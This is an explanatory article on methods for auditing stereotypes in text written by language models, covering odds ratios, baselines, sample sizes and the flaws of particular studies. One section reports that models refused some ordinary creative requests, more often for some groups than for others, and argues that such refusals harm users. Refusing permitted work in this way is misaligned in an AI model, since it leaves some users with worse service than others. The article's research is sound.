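Gemini had adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous language. At their default settings, they blocked about a third of the requests for stories and descriptions, so Ostrow and Lopez switched them off. They report that this made a negligible difference to the output, but according to the thesis, the comparison used the survey questions. It is unknown whether stories that pass the default filters contain the same distinctive words.

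The lists describe what Gemini wrote with the filters off. At the default settings, a user would have received nothing for many of these prompts, so the lists are limited as evidence about Gemini as a product.

Even then, all three models refused some requests. Ostrow and Lopez counted a text as a refusal if it contained only an apology, a warning or general statements. For LLaMA, they also counted texts that added nothing new. Most refusals came from prompts that asked a model to imagine being a member of the group or to imagine and describe one. GPT and LLaMA refused most often for lesbians, followed by gay men, while Gemini refused most often for heterosexuals. Ostrow found no clear link between how negatively people see a group and how often the models refused to write about it.

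Refusals can distort the ratios by changing the mix of texts. Suppose a model refuses most requests to describe a lesbian but still writes stories about one. Stories then make up a larger share of the text about lesbians than of the text about other groups, so any word typical of stories will look typical of lesbians. This might be another reason "mountains" is in GPT's list.

The refusals may also have been counted. LLaMA's long lists for gay men and lesbians include "request", "fulfill", "harmful" and "derogatory", which sound like parts of an apology. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions removing refusals before counting. If they stayed in, "equality" and "diverse", two of LLaMA's top words for lesbians, may come from explanations of why it would not write about them. "Discrimination", which is in LLaMA's long lists for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals but not heterosexuals, may reflect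 hardship in the stories, or it may come from refusals that explain the harm of stereotypes.

A refusal can itself be a harm. If one novelist asks for a lesbian character and gets a lecture, while another asks for a man and gets a page of description, the first has received worse service. Word ratios do not measure this, so an audit should report each group's refusal rate alongside the keyword lists.

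A model that refuses to state a stereotype may still write it into a story. The models in this study generally would not rate groups on unfavourable words, yet Gemini wrote about a bisexual woman whose village condemns her. Similarly, every model tested in Giskard's *StereoTales* study wrote stories containing associations that the same model classified as harmful when asked.

### Newer models

All three models are now out of date, so their word lists are best read as a record from 2024. No later study appears to have repeated the seven-group design on newer models, although some have tested parts of the findings.

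The contrast between women and men has held up best. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compares 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for either a son or a daughter. Stories for sons contained more agency (acting and achieving) and less communion (caring and connecting) than stories for daughters. Agency and communion largely overlap with competence and warmth. However, the prompts varied the gender of the child hearing the story, while Ostrow and Lopez varied the identity of the character.

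*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) works in the other direction, prompting models with traits that psychologists have linked to one gender and examining which gender the models give to the characters. In about 150,000 children's stories from five models by OpenAI and DeepSeek, the larger models matched the psychological findings more closely. This gives reason to doubt that the stereotypes Ostrow and Lopez found will disappear just because models improve. But the study counted only "he" and "she", and left nonbinary characters for future work.

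There is less evidence about sexual and gender minorities. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) used three methods to compare what models write when they simulate or talk to queer and non-queer people, and found identifiable differences with all three. This supports the general claim that naming a minority identity changes the text, but it doesn't establish whether "challenges" would still stand out in a current model's stories about nonbinary characters.

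## What has it shown for reference letters, named characters and campaign messages?

A stereotype in a reference letter can keep someone from getting a job, so Wan and colleagues looked for gender differences in letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca. Alpaca is a small open model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's first LLaMA. Both models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the study's categories and its way of calculating odds ratios.

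Wan and colleagues based their expectations on research on human-written letters. Those letters tend to describe men in *agentic* terms, such as assertive or ambitious, and women in *communal* terms, such as helpful or compassionate. Readers generally find agentic candidates more hirable.

### Short prompts and word categories

In the first experiment, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from prompts that gave only a simple description of the candidate. This was too little text to calculate reliable odds ratios for single words, so Wan and colleagues made nine word lists, or *lexicon categories*, each standing for one trait, and counted each list as if it were a single word. A category's odds ratio is above 1 if its words are relatively more common in the letters for men, and below 1 if they are relatively more common in the letters for women.

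The Masculine category had the highest ratio, 1.25, followed by Agentic at 1.18. Ability, Leadership and Standout (words of high praise) were between 1.06 and 1.08, and Professional was 1.00. Communal (0.91), Feminine (0.85) and Personal (0.84) were more associated with women.

These differences are small. If agentic words made up 2% of the letters for men, a ratio of 1.18 would mean that they made up about 1.7% of the letters for women. Wan and colleagues call the associations significant but report no test or confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether a ratio of 1.06 reflects more than chance. The directions are more persuasive than the sizes, because eight of the nine categories leaned the way research on human letters predicts and the ninth leaned neither way.

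### The same biography for a man and a woman

In the second experiment, the prompt also contained a biography from Sun and Peng's Wikipedia collection. Wan and colleagues swapped names and genders so that the same career went to a man and to a woman. After removing failed attempts, they had 6,028 letters by ChatGPT and 4,228 by Alpaca, enough to rank single nouns and adjectives. These are the ten adjectives that leaned most towards each sex, in alphabetical order:

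| Model | Letters for men | Letters for women |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | authentic, broad, charming, generous, humble, kind, past, proud, reputable, respectful | amazing, contemporary, emotional, environmental, indelible, multi, stunning, unnoticed, warm, weekly |
| Alpaca | biggest, classic, dependable, motivated, non, orange, political, prolific, punctual, reliable | beautiful, highest, illustrious, impeccable, inspiring, organizational, prepared, ready, remarkable, responsible |

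"Warm", "emotional" and "beautiful" fit the stereotype of women. But ChatGPT's list for men includes "kind", "generous" and "charming", and Alpaca's list for women includes "responsible" and "prepared", which are no less professional than "reliable" and "punctual". Words such as "weekly", "multi" and "orange" have no obvious connection with gender. Since men and women had the same biographies, these words probably ranked high by chance. The noun lists have a different problem, because several words, such as "man", "father", "actress" and "mother", follow from the candidate's gender.

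To check whether the lists were stereotyped overall, Wan and colleagues used WEAT, the word-embedding test that Sun and Peng had applied to their events. They measured whether the words for men lay closer to male names and the words for women closer to female names, then did the same with words about careers and families. All eight scores were positive, the stereotyped direction, and ranged from 0.39 to 1.01.

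However, they ran the test only on words that fitted one of their nine categories, and this can inflate the score. The WEAT score is the difference between the two lists' average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. Suppose two of the ten words for men have an association of +1 with male names, two of the ten words for women have −1, and the other sixteen have 0. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the score is 0.89. If a researcher drops the sixteen neutral words first, the averages become 1 and −1, the standard deviation becomes 1, and the score rises to 2, the maximum, even though the model's writing is the same.

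Dropping neutral words doesn't determine whether a score is positive or negative, so the eight positive results are still some evidence. But the Personal category probably includes "father" and "mother", which lie close to male and female names regardless of how the letters describe the candidates.

The study's best evidence about agency comes from a classifier rather than from odds ratios. Wan and colleagues trained the classifier to label sentences as agentic or communal, and found that both models' letters for men had a higher percentage of agentic sentences than their letters for women. The p-values were below 10⁻¹⁶, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If half the letters were for each sex, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is not large. However, ChatGPT wrote the sentences used to train the classifier, so the labels partly reflect what ChatGPT produces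 when asked for agentic writing.

They also conclude that the models amplify bias when they invent details that are not in the biography, but their tests do not establish this. Invented sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters for women. For men, they tested only whether invented sentences were *more* agentic, and the one-sided p-value of 1.00 means that those sentences were less agentic too. For formality and positivity, the invented sentences also differed from the full letters in the same direction for both sexes.

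### The letter test on newer models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) reused the short-prompt test on 16 newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote letters for 24 women named Kelly and 24 men named Joseph. The researchers calculated odds ratios for five categories, ranked the models by how stereotyped their letters were, and compared this ranking with the models' answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure sexism in people.

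The models that gave less sexist answers tended to write more stereotyped letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism on the questionnaire but wrote of one woman's "warm and generous spirit". Giskard found a similar mismatch in stories, so there is good reason to examine what models write as well as how they answer direct questions.

The ranking is less reliable, because the word lists are crude. The agentic list includes "do", and the counting rule accepts any word that begins with a listed entry. It would therefore count the "doubt" in "I have no doubt", a stock phrase in reference letters, as agentic. The test also uses only one name for each sex, so it can't separate the effect of gender from anything else the models associate with Kelly or Joseph.

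### Characters with Arab and Western names

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, avoided that last problem by using long lists of Arab and Western names collected from a database and web pages. They asked several models, in Arabic, for a story about a character with each name. They then divided each adjective's odds in the stories about Western names by its odds in those about Arab names, so a low ratio marks a word as typical of Arab characters. They analysed male and female names separately.

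"Poor" was more typical of Arab characters in several models, while "wealthy" was more typical of Western ones. Stories about Arab characters also used more adjectives that describe people as traditional, men as dominant and women as benevolent. Stories about Western characters used more adjectives that describe people as likeable and high-status.

These themes depend on sorting by hand. Naous and colleagues looked at the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest, and picked out those that matched stereotypical traits from earlier research. Their chart shows only those adjectives, so readers cannot see how many of the others were as uninformative as "orange" and "weekly".

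The finding about poverty is convincing because it was checked against the stories. Stories about Arab characters often began with someone "born into a poor and modest family", an opening that was less common for Western characters, so "poor" described the characters and not, say, a harvest. The models may have been imitating folk tales, in which poor heroes are common, but doing so for Arab names and not for Western ones would itself be stereotyping. Counting these openings would show how large the difference is.

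### Climate messages for men, women and four age groups

Islam studied prompts that each asked for a 50-word message encouraging a particular kind of person, such as a man over 65, to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The user therefore wants the messages to differ somewhat between groups, and the question is whether the differences follow stereotypes.

The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1. Two genders, four age groups and two positions on energy make 16 messages per model, or eight for each gender. Those eight messages total only about 400 words, and Islam acknowledges that ratios from so little text are unstable. Like Wan and colleagues, Islam pooled words into nine categories.

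Let a be the number of words from one category in the messages for men, and A the number of words from all nine categories in those messages. Let b and B be the same counts for women. Islam's odds ratio is

[(a + 1) / (A − a + 1)] / [(b + 1) / (B − b + 1)]

Adding 1 to each count, a form of *smoothing*, prevents division by zero when a category is missing. For age, Islam uses one age group in place of men and the other three combined in place of women.

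In a worked example, Islam supposes that "driven" occurs 25 times among 500 adjectives for men and 10 times among 600 for women, and gives the odds ratio as about 2.47. The correct answer is (26/476) / (11/591), or about 2.93. The counts are invented, so the mistake does not affect the results.

The table shows the ratios for gender alongside those from the 120 ChatGPT letters. Numbers above 1 lean towards men.

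| Category | ChatGPT letters | GPT-4o messages | Llama 3.3 messages | Mistral messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 1.18 | 4.03 | 1.44 | 4.20 |
| Masculine | 1.25 | 2.01 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Leadership | 1.07 | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| Standout | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 1.12 |
| Ability | 1.08 | 0.33 | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| Professional | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.43 | 3.58 |
| Communal | 0.91 | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.12 |
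| Feminine | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Personal | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The larger ratios for the messages could come from small word counts, so they do not show that newer models are more biased. If the messages for men and for women each contained 40 words from the lists, three agentic words for men and none for women would give a ratio of 4.3. The repeated values also suggest small counts. Three of Mistral's categories have a ratio of 1.14 and two have 1.12, probably because each category came up equally often for men and women. With equal counts, the formula still gives a ratio slightly above 1 if the messages for women contain more listed words overall.

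The formula also makes the categories depend on each other, because it compares each one only with the other listed words. Suppose the messages for men contain 20 agentic and 20 communal words, and the messages for women contain 10 agentic and 20 communal words. The communal ratio is about 0.5 even though the communal counts are identical, because the men's messages contain more agentic words. Dividing by all the words in the messages would largely avoid this.

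Some of the lists also overlap with each other and with the prompts. "Aggress", "force" and "outspoken" are in both the Masculine and the Agentic list, so those two ratios are not independent evidence. The Masculine list includes "man", "guy" and "dude", and the Feminine list includes "woman", "lady" and "girl", which are all natural ways to address the person named in the prompt. The age lists have the same weakness, since they count "young" as a word for energy and "senior" as a word for frailty. They also count "power" as a word for energy, even though the messages are about oil, gas and solar panels.

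The age results have a more serious problem, because the published formula can't have produced the published numbers. GPT-4o's ratios for warmth are 1.54 for ages 18–24, 4.50 for 25–44, 12.12 for 45–64 and 6.27 for 65 and over. A ratio above 1 should mean a group gets more of the category than the other three combined, which can't be true of all four groups. Smoothing could push all four ratios slightly above 1, but not as high as the published values.

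Categories that GPT-4o apparently never used, such as coldness and risk, have ratios between 0.02 and 0.03. With 1 added to each count, the formula would give ratios of about 3, because the other three groups together have roughly three times as many listed words. Islam also reports that warmth peaks for seniors, but in the table it peaks for ages 45–64 in all three models. These age ratios can't be used until someone recalculates them.

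Islam's larger experiment added a theme, such as patriotism or human health, and a region of the United States to each prompt. It produced 1,320 messages, enough to rank individual words. GPT-4o's lists for men include "trailblazer", "adventure" and "smart", while its lists for women include "comfort", "home" and "warm". GPT-4o's lists also include "grandkid" for men and "turtle" for women. Llama's adjectives for women include "independent" and "empowered". Islam's WEAT scores for these lists are all positive but mostly close to zero, ranging from 0.004 to 0.218.

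A clearer gender difference appeared in words that these lists of nouns and adjectives leave out. For all three models, Islam compared words of certainty, such as "will" and "must", with hedges, such as "might" and "could". Messages for men were significantly less hedged. But Islam counts "can" as a hedge, so slogans like "together, we can" may account for some of the gap.

### Patterns that recur

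The best-supported pattern is that models use more agentic language for men. The Agentic ratio is above 1 in all four columns of the table, and *Once Upon a Bias* provides a much larger test. In its bedtime stories, agency words were 8.5% more common for sons than for daughters (95% confidence interval about 7.8% to 9.3%), and communion words were 6.7% less common. These figures are ratios of rates per 1,000 words, not odds ratios, so a rise in one category does not force a fall in another.

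Human judgments only partly supported that result. Three people read 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son, and judged which story showed more communion and which showed more agency. Their judgments of communion correlated fairly well with the word counts (0.67), but the correlation for agency was 0.25, and its confidence interval included zero. A model may use more agentic words for boys without giving them noticeably more active stories.

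Personal and family language shows the opposite pattern. The Personal ratio is below 1 in all four columns, and family words were 3.7% less common in the stories for sons. Sun and Peng's finding about weddings in women's career sections is a similar pattern in human writing. The evidence for communal language is more mixed, because Islam's ratios for GPT-4o and Mistral are slightly above 1. Ability and Professional show no consistent pattern.

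Even the difference in agency does not appear in every kind of document. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés from several model families and found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words. A résumé mostly lists jobs and qualifications, so it may leave a model less room to describe someone's character than a letter or a story does.

Single words recur across studies less often than categories do, and some are tied to women in one study and men in another. "Trailblazer" and "force" are among ChatGPT's nouns for women in the reference letters but among GPT-4o's nouns for men in the climate messages. "Kind" was associated more with men in ChatGPT's letters, whereas "kindness" stood out for women in Ostrow and Lopez's stories.

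A few words were more consistent across models. "Warm" leaned towards women in both ChatGPT's letters and GPT-4o's messages. "Beautiful" also leaned towards women for Alpaca, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.3, though all three belong to the same family of models. "Adventure" leaned towards men in LLaMA 2's stories and GPT-4o's messages.

No published study appears to have used odds ratios on the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in *Once Upon a Bias* is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. It had the largest estimated shift in the study. Its stories for sons had about 49% more agency words per communion word than its stories for daughters, compared with 16% more for all the models together.

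## How does the ratio treat common, generic words?

The ratio filters out generic words like "eyes" and "hair" because a model uses them at about the same rate for every group. For the same reason, it weakens any association that several groups share. It also doesn't reflect how much of the text a word makes up.

### Associations that several groups share

Suppose a model writes 10,000 words about each of seven groups. It uses "struggle" 90 times for some of them and 10 times for each of the others. The ratio for a group with 90 uses depends on how many groups have 90:

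| Groups with 90 uses | Ratio against the pooled baseline | Ratio against the rest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

If the model associates "struggle" with only one group, the word will probably be near the top of that group's list. If it associates "struggle" with three groups, a word that appears 25 times for one group and 10 times for each of the others would rank higher than "struggle", with a pooled ratio of 2.06. If it associates "struggle" with all seven, the word drops off the list, like "courage" in the earlier example.

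"Love" may be a real example of a common word that ranks lower by ratio because it is used for several groups. In Ostrow and Lopez's study, it was GPT's most frequent word for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals, but it was among GPT's top five words by ratio only for gay men. The published lists don't include the ratios, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Whether muting is a flaw depends on what counts as a stereotype. Under Bordalo and colleagues' theory, a trait that everyone shares would not be a stereotype of any group. Krueger, Hall and colleagues (2008) found in *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes* that people do not always judge this way. They asked 184 students to estimate what percentage of women and of men had each of 12 traits, such as "warm" and "assertive", and to rate how typical each trait was of one sex.

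When the question mentioned only one sex, the ratings depended mainly on how common the students thought the trait was in that sex. The estimated difference between the sexes had less than half as much effect. When the question asked for a comparison, both estimates had about equal effects. People can therefore see a trait as typical of several groups at once, and a ratio will understate such stereotypes.

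### The choice of groups

Muting also means a group's score can change even if its text stays the same. Suppose "struggle" appears 90 times each for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals, and 10 times each for the other four groups. The pooled ratio for gay men is 2.03. If the auditor leaves out lesbians and bisexuals, it rises to 3.46. If the auditor studies only gay men, lesbians and bisexuals, it falls to 1.

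A further complication with the rest baseline is that each group is compared with different text. Islam compares each age group with the other three and presents the results as consistent contrasts. But suppose a model uses "retirement" 30 times per 10,000 words for each of the two older groups and 5 times for each of the two younger ones. The ratio for people over 65 is then only 2.25, because their baseline includes the 45–64 group. It would be 6 against the two younger groups alone.

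One solution is to compare every group with the same fixed group. In the "struggle" example, using heterosexuals as the fixed group gives a ratio of 9 for all three minority groups. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of people from five ethnic groups and three genders. They used White people as the fixed group for ethnicity and men as the fixed group for gender. "Culture", "traditional", "proud" and "heritage" stood out for several of the non-White groups. A pooled baseline would have given these words lower scores because the groups share them.

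The auditor then has to decide in advance which group is the default, a limitation that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A trope that the model also applies to the default group still drops out of the results.

To find tropes that a model applies to everyone, an auditor needs text from outside the set of groups. In *Querying keywords*, Baker compared a million words of gay men's erotic stories with a million words of lesbian ones and found 1,055 keywords, which showed only how the two sets differed. Baker then compared each set with a collection of general American English and found that words such as "tease" and "beg" were unusually common in both.

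The drawback is that genre words become keywords again. Baker points out that "sex" would be a keyword of almost any erotic writing compared with general English. Similarly, "village" would probably be a keyword for all seven groups in a set of model-written stories. Comparing against the same model's stories about unspecified characters would avoid this, but such characters are rarely neutral, as discussed earlier under unmarked prompts.

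A simpler precaution is to print each word's rate for every group beside its ratio. For example, a row of 90, 90, 90, 10, 10, 10, 10 makes it obvious that the first three groups share an association with the word.

### Words that come from the prompt

If a prompt asks for a story about a lesbian, the story will probably contain the word "lesbian" or "woman". "Woman", "man", "gay", "gender" and "sexuality" fill 11 of the 105 places in Ostrow and Lopez's table.

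Keyword lists that include pronouns have more common, generic words. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the top three words were "her", "woman" and "she" for women, and "his", "he" and "man" for men. Their list for Asian people includes "an", presumably because "Asian" begins with a vowel.

An auditor can delete the labels before counting. For one of their checks, Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit references to gender, race or ethnicity, then trained classifiers to recognise each group from the remaining words. Average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4's descriptions and 92% for GPT-3.5's, which suggests that plenty of distinctive language remained, although the baseline for comparison is high. Each classifier only had to decide whether a text was about one particular group, and for a group that supplies a fifteenth of the texts, always answering "no" is right 93% of the time.

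Deleting labels can also remove evidence. The distinctive words for nonbinary people in the same study included "gender", "identity", "norms" and "expectations". Cheng and colleagues object that such descriptions define nonbinary people by their relationship to gender, and an auditor who deleted "gender" as a label would lose some of the evidence for that objection. How often a model repeats a label may matter too. If it writes "bisexual" ten times in a story about a bisexual woman and "heterosexual" once in a story about a heterosexual woman, it makes sexuality the subject of only the first story.

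It is therefore better to move the labels and their rates into a separate table than to throw them away. The auditor should also decide what counts as a label before seeing the results. "Fluid" and "sexual", both in LLaMA's top-five lists, could be labels or descriptions, and an auditor who decides afterwards could be influenced by what they hoped to find.

### Filtering by type of word

Many studies remove some words before ranking the rest. The lightest filter is a *stop-word list*, a list of very common words such as "the", "and" and "not" that a program ignores. The ratio makes much of this filtering unnecessary, since "the" will have a ratio near 1 anyway. The filter still matters for function words whose rates differ between groups.

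Some of the common words that the ratio picks out are noise, like "an", but others are informative. Cheng and colleagues found that "not", "neither" and "nor" were among the distinctive words for nonbinary people. The models may be describing nonbinary people by what they are not, although Cheng and colleagues note that the word "nonbinary" is itself a negation. Baker's most widespread keywords were mainly predictable, such as female pronouns in the lesbian stories, but he also noticed more first-person pronouns in the gay men's stories. A stop-word list would normally remove all of these words.

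Keeping only content words, as Ostrow and Lopez did, has the same effect and also removes hedges such as "might" and "could", for which Islam found a clear gender difference. Keeping only adjectives, as Naous and colleagues did for stories about Arab and Western characters, gives lists that are easier to interpret, because adjectives often describe the character. But it would remove "headscarf" and "hijab", which stood out in the descriptions of Middle Eastern people, and all the verbs that describe what happens in a story.

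A filter can change the ratios of the words that remain, for the same reason that Islam's categories affected one another. If the text about women has more adjectives than the text about men, an adjective used equally often in both will make up a smaller share of the adjectives about women. Auditors can avoid this by calculating the ratios from the full text and filtering the list afterwards.

### Small shifts in common words

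A ratio measures relative change, so it can rank a word highly even if readers seldom meet it. In this invented example, the other six groups all use each word at the same rate:

| Word | Uses per 10,000 words, group text | Uses per 10,000 words, each other group | Ratio against the rest baseline | Difference in rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 50 |
| kind | 30 | 15 | 2 | 15 |
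| healer | 8 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

The two right-hand columns rank the words in opposite orders. The shift adds two or three uses of "love" to a 500-word story, but only one use of "healer" to about every three such stories.

Ranking by difference has the opposite bias. Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, explain that the difference cannot exceed the higher of the two rates. "Healer" could not have a difference of 50 per 10,000 words unless the model used it at least that often for one of the groups. Common words therefore dominate the list, even when the differences in their use are unsurprising.

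Auditors should report both numbers, as medical researchers already do. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that a relative effect alone can lead readers to overstate a result when the outcome is rare.

One of its examples also shows that a ratio can make a common outcome look unimportant. In a trial of two types of stomach drug, 18.3% of patients on one type died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 17.5% on the other. The ratio is only 1.05, but the difference is about nine deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

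Neither number measures the effect on readers. Bordalo and colleagues' theory assumes that people respond to relative differences, so the same absolute gap has more influence when a trait is rare in the comparison group. If that also applies to words in stories, it is a reason to keep the ratio. A word's meaning matters too, because one use of "deviant" may do more harm than several extra uses of "love".

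### Measures that balance rare and common words

Other formulas fall between the ratio and the difference. In *Simple maths for keywords*, Kilgarriff adds a constant to both rates before dividing. One of his invented words occurs 10 times per million words in one text and never in the other. Another occurs 200 times per million in the first text and 100 in the second, and a third occurs 12,000 and 10,000 times. With a constant of 1, the rarest word scores highest, at 11. With 100, the middle word scores highest, at 1.5, and with 1,000, the most common word does, at 1.18. As the constant grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by difference.

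The choice of constant can greatly change which words make the list. Kilgarriff compared student essays in the arts and humanities with essays in the social sciences. With a constant of 10, the top 15 words included "poem", "historian" and "narrator". With a constant of 1,000, they included "history", "he" and "she". Only "god" was in both lists. No constant is correct for every purpose, so auditors should report the value they used and try others.

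Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, compared ten measures on labels that software had assigned to photographs. For each measure, they calculated how much more strongly each of nearly 20,000 labels was associated with "man" or "woman", and took the 100 labels with the largest gaps. They then checked how many images had each label:

| Measure | Rarest label in the top 100 | Commonest label in the top 100 |
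|---|---|---|
| PMI | 15 images | 10,551 images |
| Normalised PMI | 34 images | 270,748 images |
| t-test | 960 images | 562,445 images |
| Difference in rates | 6,104 images | 785,045 images |

Ranking by the gap in PMI gives the same order as ranking by a plain ratio between the two groups. The top labels for women by this measure included "Dido Flip", a hairstyle, and "Treggings". Ranking by the plain difference between the two groups instead produced "Beauty", "Happiness" and "Smile". It also put "Female", "Woman", "Girl" and "Lady" in the first four places, so changing the measure does not solve the problem of group labels.

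Although PMI doesn't favour rare labels in theory, Aka and colleagues explain that a rare label can get a huge ratio in practice if it appears with one of the two groups in only one image.

They recommend normalised PMI because it finds both rare and common labels. It divides PMI by −log P(w, g), where P(w, g) is the probability that a word drawn at random from the pooled text is w and comes from the text about group g. This divisor is smaller for common words, so their scores shrink less.

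Normalising PMI has a modest effect for word counts like those in the "love" example. With seven equal groups, "healer" has a PMI of 2 and "love" has 0.49. Normalising changes these scores to 0.153 and 0.055, which narrows the gap from about fourfold to 2.8-fold but leaves "healer" first. Aka and colleagues didn't ask people which labels they considered stereotyped, so their results show that normalised PMI covers a wider range of frequencies, but not whether it is better at finding stereotypes.

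## How much text does the method need?

A few dozen stories per group are enough to measure common words, but not the rare words that usually top a list ranked by ratio. Most distinct words in a small sample occur only once or twice, and a ratio based on so few uses is largely due to chance.

### Small counts and ties

In the survey half of their study, Ostrow and Lopez asked each model ten times for five keywords about each group. This gave only 50 words per group, so a single use of a word made up 2% of the group's text. They ranked the keywords by frequency, and ranking them by odds ratio would not have worked with so little text.

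Seven groups with 50 keywords each have 350 in total. A word used once, for one group only, has a probability of 1/50 in that group's text and 1/350 in the pooled baseline. Its ratio is 7, the maximum for seven equal groups. A word that appears in all ten answers for one group and nowhere else also has a ratio of 7 (10/50 divided by 10/350). In a longer text, a word used 40 times for one group only would also have a ratio of 7. Against the rest baseline, all three ratios are infinite. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, points out that the ratio is infinite whether such a word occurs once or several thousand times.

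Ties like these can fill the top of a list. Any word that occurs only once in the pool gets the maximum ratio for the group it appears in. If a word occurs twice, both uses have a one in seven chance of falling in the same group, even if the model treats all the groups alike. If they fall in different groups, the word gets a ratio of 3.5 for each, which still looks high. When hundreds of words tie for first place, the "top five" may just be the first five in alphabetical order.

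### How precise is a ratio?

The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. Suppose a word occurs a times in one text and b times in another, and the two texts contain c and d other words. The standard error of the log-odds ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Since c and d are usually in the thousands, the last two terms hardly matter, and the precision depends on how often the word occurs. The 95% confidence interval is the log-odds ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Taking the exponential of both ends converts them to odds ratios.

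If a word appears three times in one text and once in another of equal length, the log-odds ratio is about the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and its standard error is √(1/3 + 1), or 1.15. The 95% interval runs from −1.16 to 3.36 on the log scale, which corresponds to odds ratios from about 0.3 to 29, so the word could be more common in either text.

| Uses in two equal texts | Odds ratio | Standard error of its logarithm | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
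|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.3 to 29 |
| 30 and 10 | 3 | 0.37 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| 300 and 100 | 3 | 0.12 | 2.4 to 3.8 |

Each row has ten times as much text as the one above. A hundred times as much text makes the standard error ten times smaller.

The interval formula assumes two separate texts, so it does not apply directly to the pooled baseline, which includes the group text. An auditor can calculate the interval against the rest baseline and convert both ends with the conversion formula given earlier. For example, "healer" occurred 12 times in the 10,000 words about women and 9 times in the 60,000 words about the other groups. Its ratio against the rest is 8, with an interval of 3.4 to 19. This converts to a pooled ratio of 4, with an interval of 2.5 to 5.3.

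An auditor can also use the formula to work out how much text to collect. Estimating a ratio of 3 to within a factor of two either way takes about 11 uses of the word in the baseline and 32 in the other text. If the word occurs once per 10,000 words in the baseline, each text needs to be about 110,000 words long, or 275 stories of 400 words.

Valentini and colleagues supply this interval for their PMI-based measure, and they had far more text than most audits of language models. They used all of English Wikipedia to calculate that "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to appear near female terms as near male ones. They also ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences, a cutoff that would have excluded "healer", which has 21 uses in the pool.

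The study also used the standard errors to give less weight to less precise estimates. It compared how strongly the names of occupations leaned towards women in Wikipedia with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. The correlation was 0.69 without weighting and 0.79 with it. In a similar test on first names, weighting lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. Imprecise estimates therefore seem to have obscured the pattern for occupations, but not for names.

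### Testing many words at once

An interval for one word does not account for the thousands of others the auditor has checked. Suppose an auditor tests 2,000 words and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model treats the groups alike. Even if the model does treat them alike, about 100 of the 2,000 words will pass by chance.

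The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000025 here. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it discards many real differences. Valentini and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.000025, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its threshold and keeps that word and every word before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the words kept should be false positives. Most of the occupations in the Wikipedia test still had a significant gender association after this correction.

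Neither correction changes the ratios, and the highest ones are usually too high. A word reaches the top of the list partly because of a real association and partly because chance raised its count in this sample, so its ratio will probably be lower in a second batch of stories. An auditor can allow for this by using half the stories to find the words and the other half to measure their ratios.

### Repeated words in one story

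The standard error formula also assumes that each use of a word is a separate piece of evidence. This is a poor assumption for stories, because a story that mentions a dragon once will probably mention it again, and twelve uses of "dragon" in one story are evidence of only one story about a dragon.

Suppose a model writes 50 stories about men and 50 about women, all of similar length. One story about a man uses "dragon" 12 times, one about a woman uses it twice, and no other story uses it. The odds ratio is about 6, with an interval of 1.3 to 27, so the word appears to be associated with men even though only one story in each group uses it.

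In *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (2016), Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues compared 203 British fiction texts by men with 206 by women. The name "Matilda" occurred 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, or 56.7 and 20.2 times per million words. The chi-squared and log-likelihood ratio tests, which treat every word as independent, gave p-values below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men came from one text, while four of the women's texts used the name. A test that treated each text as a unit gave a p-value of 0.78, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

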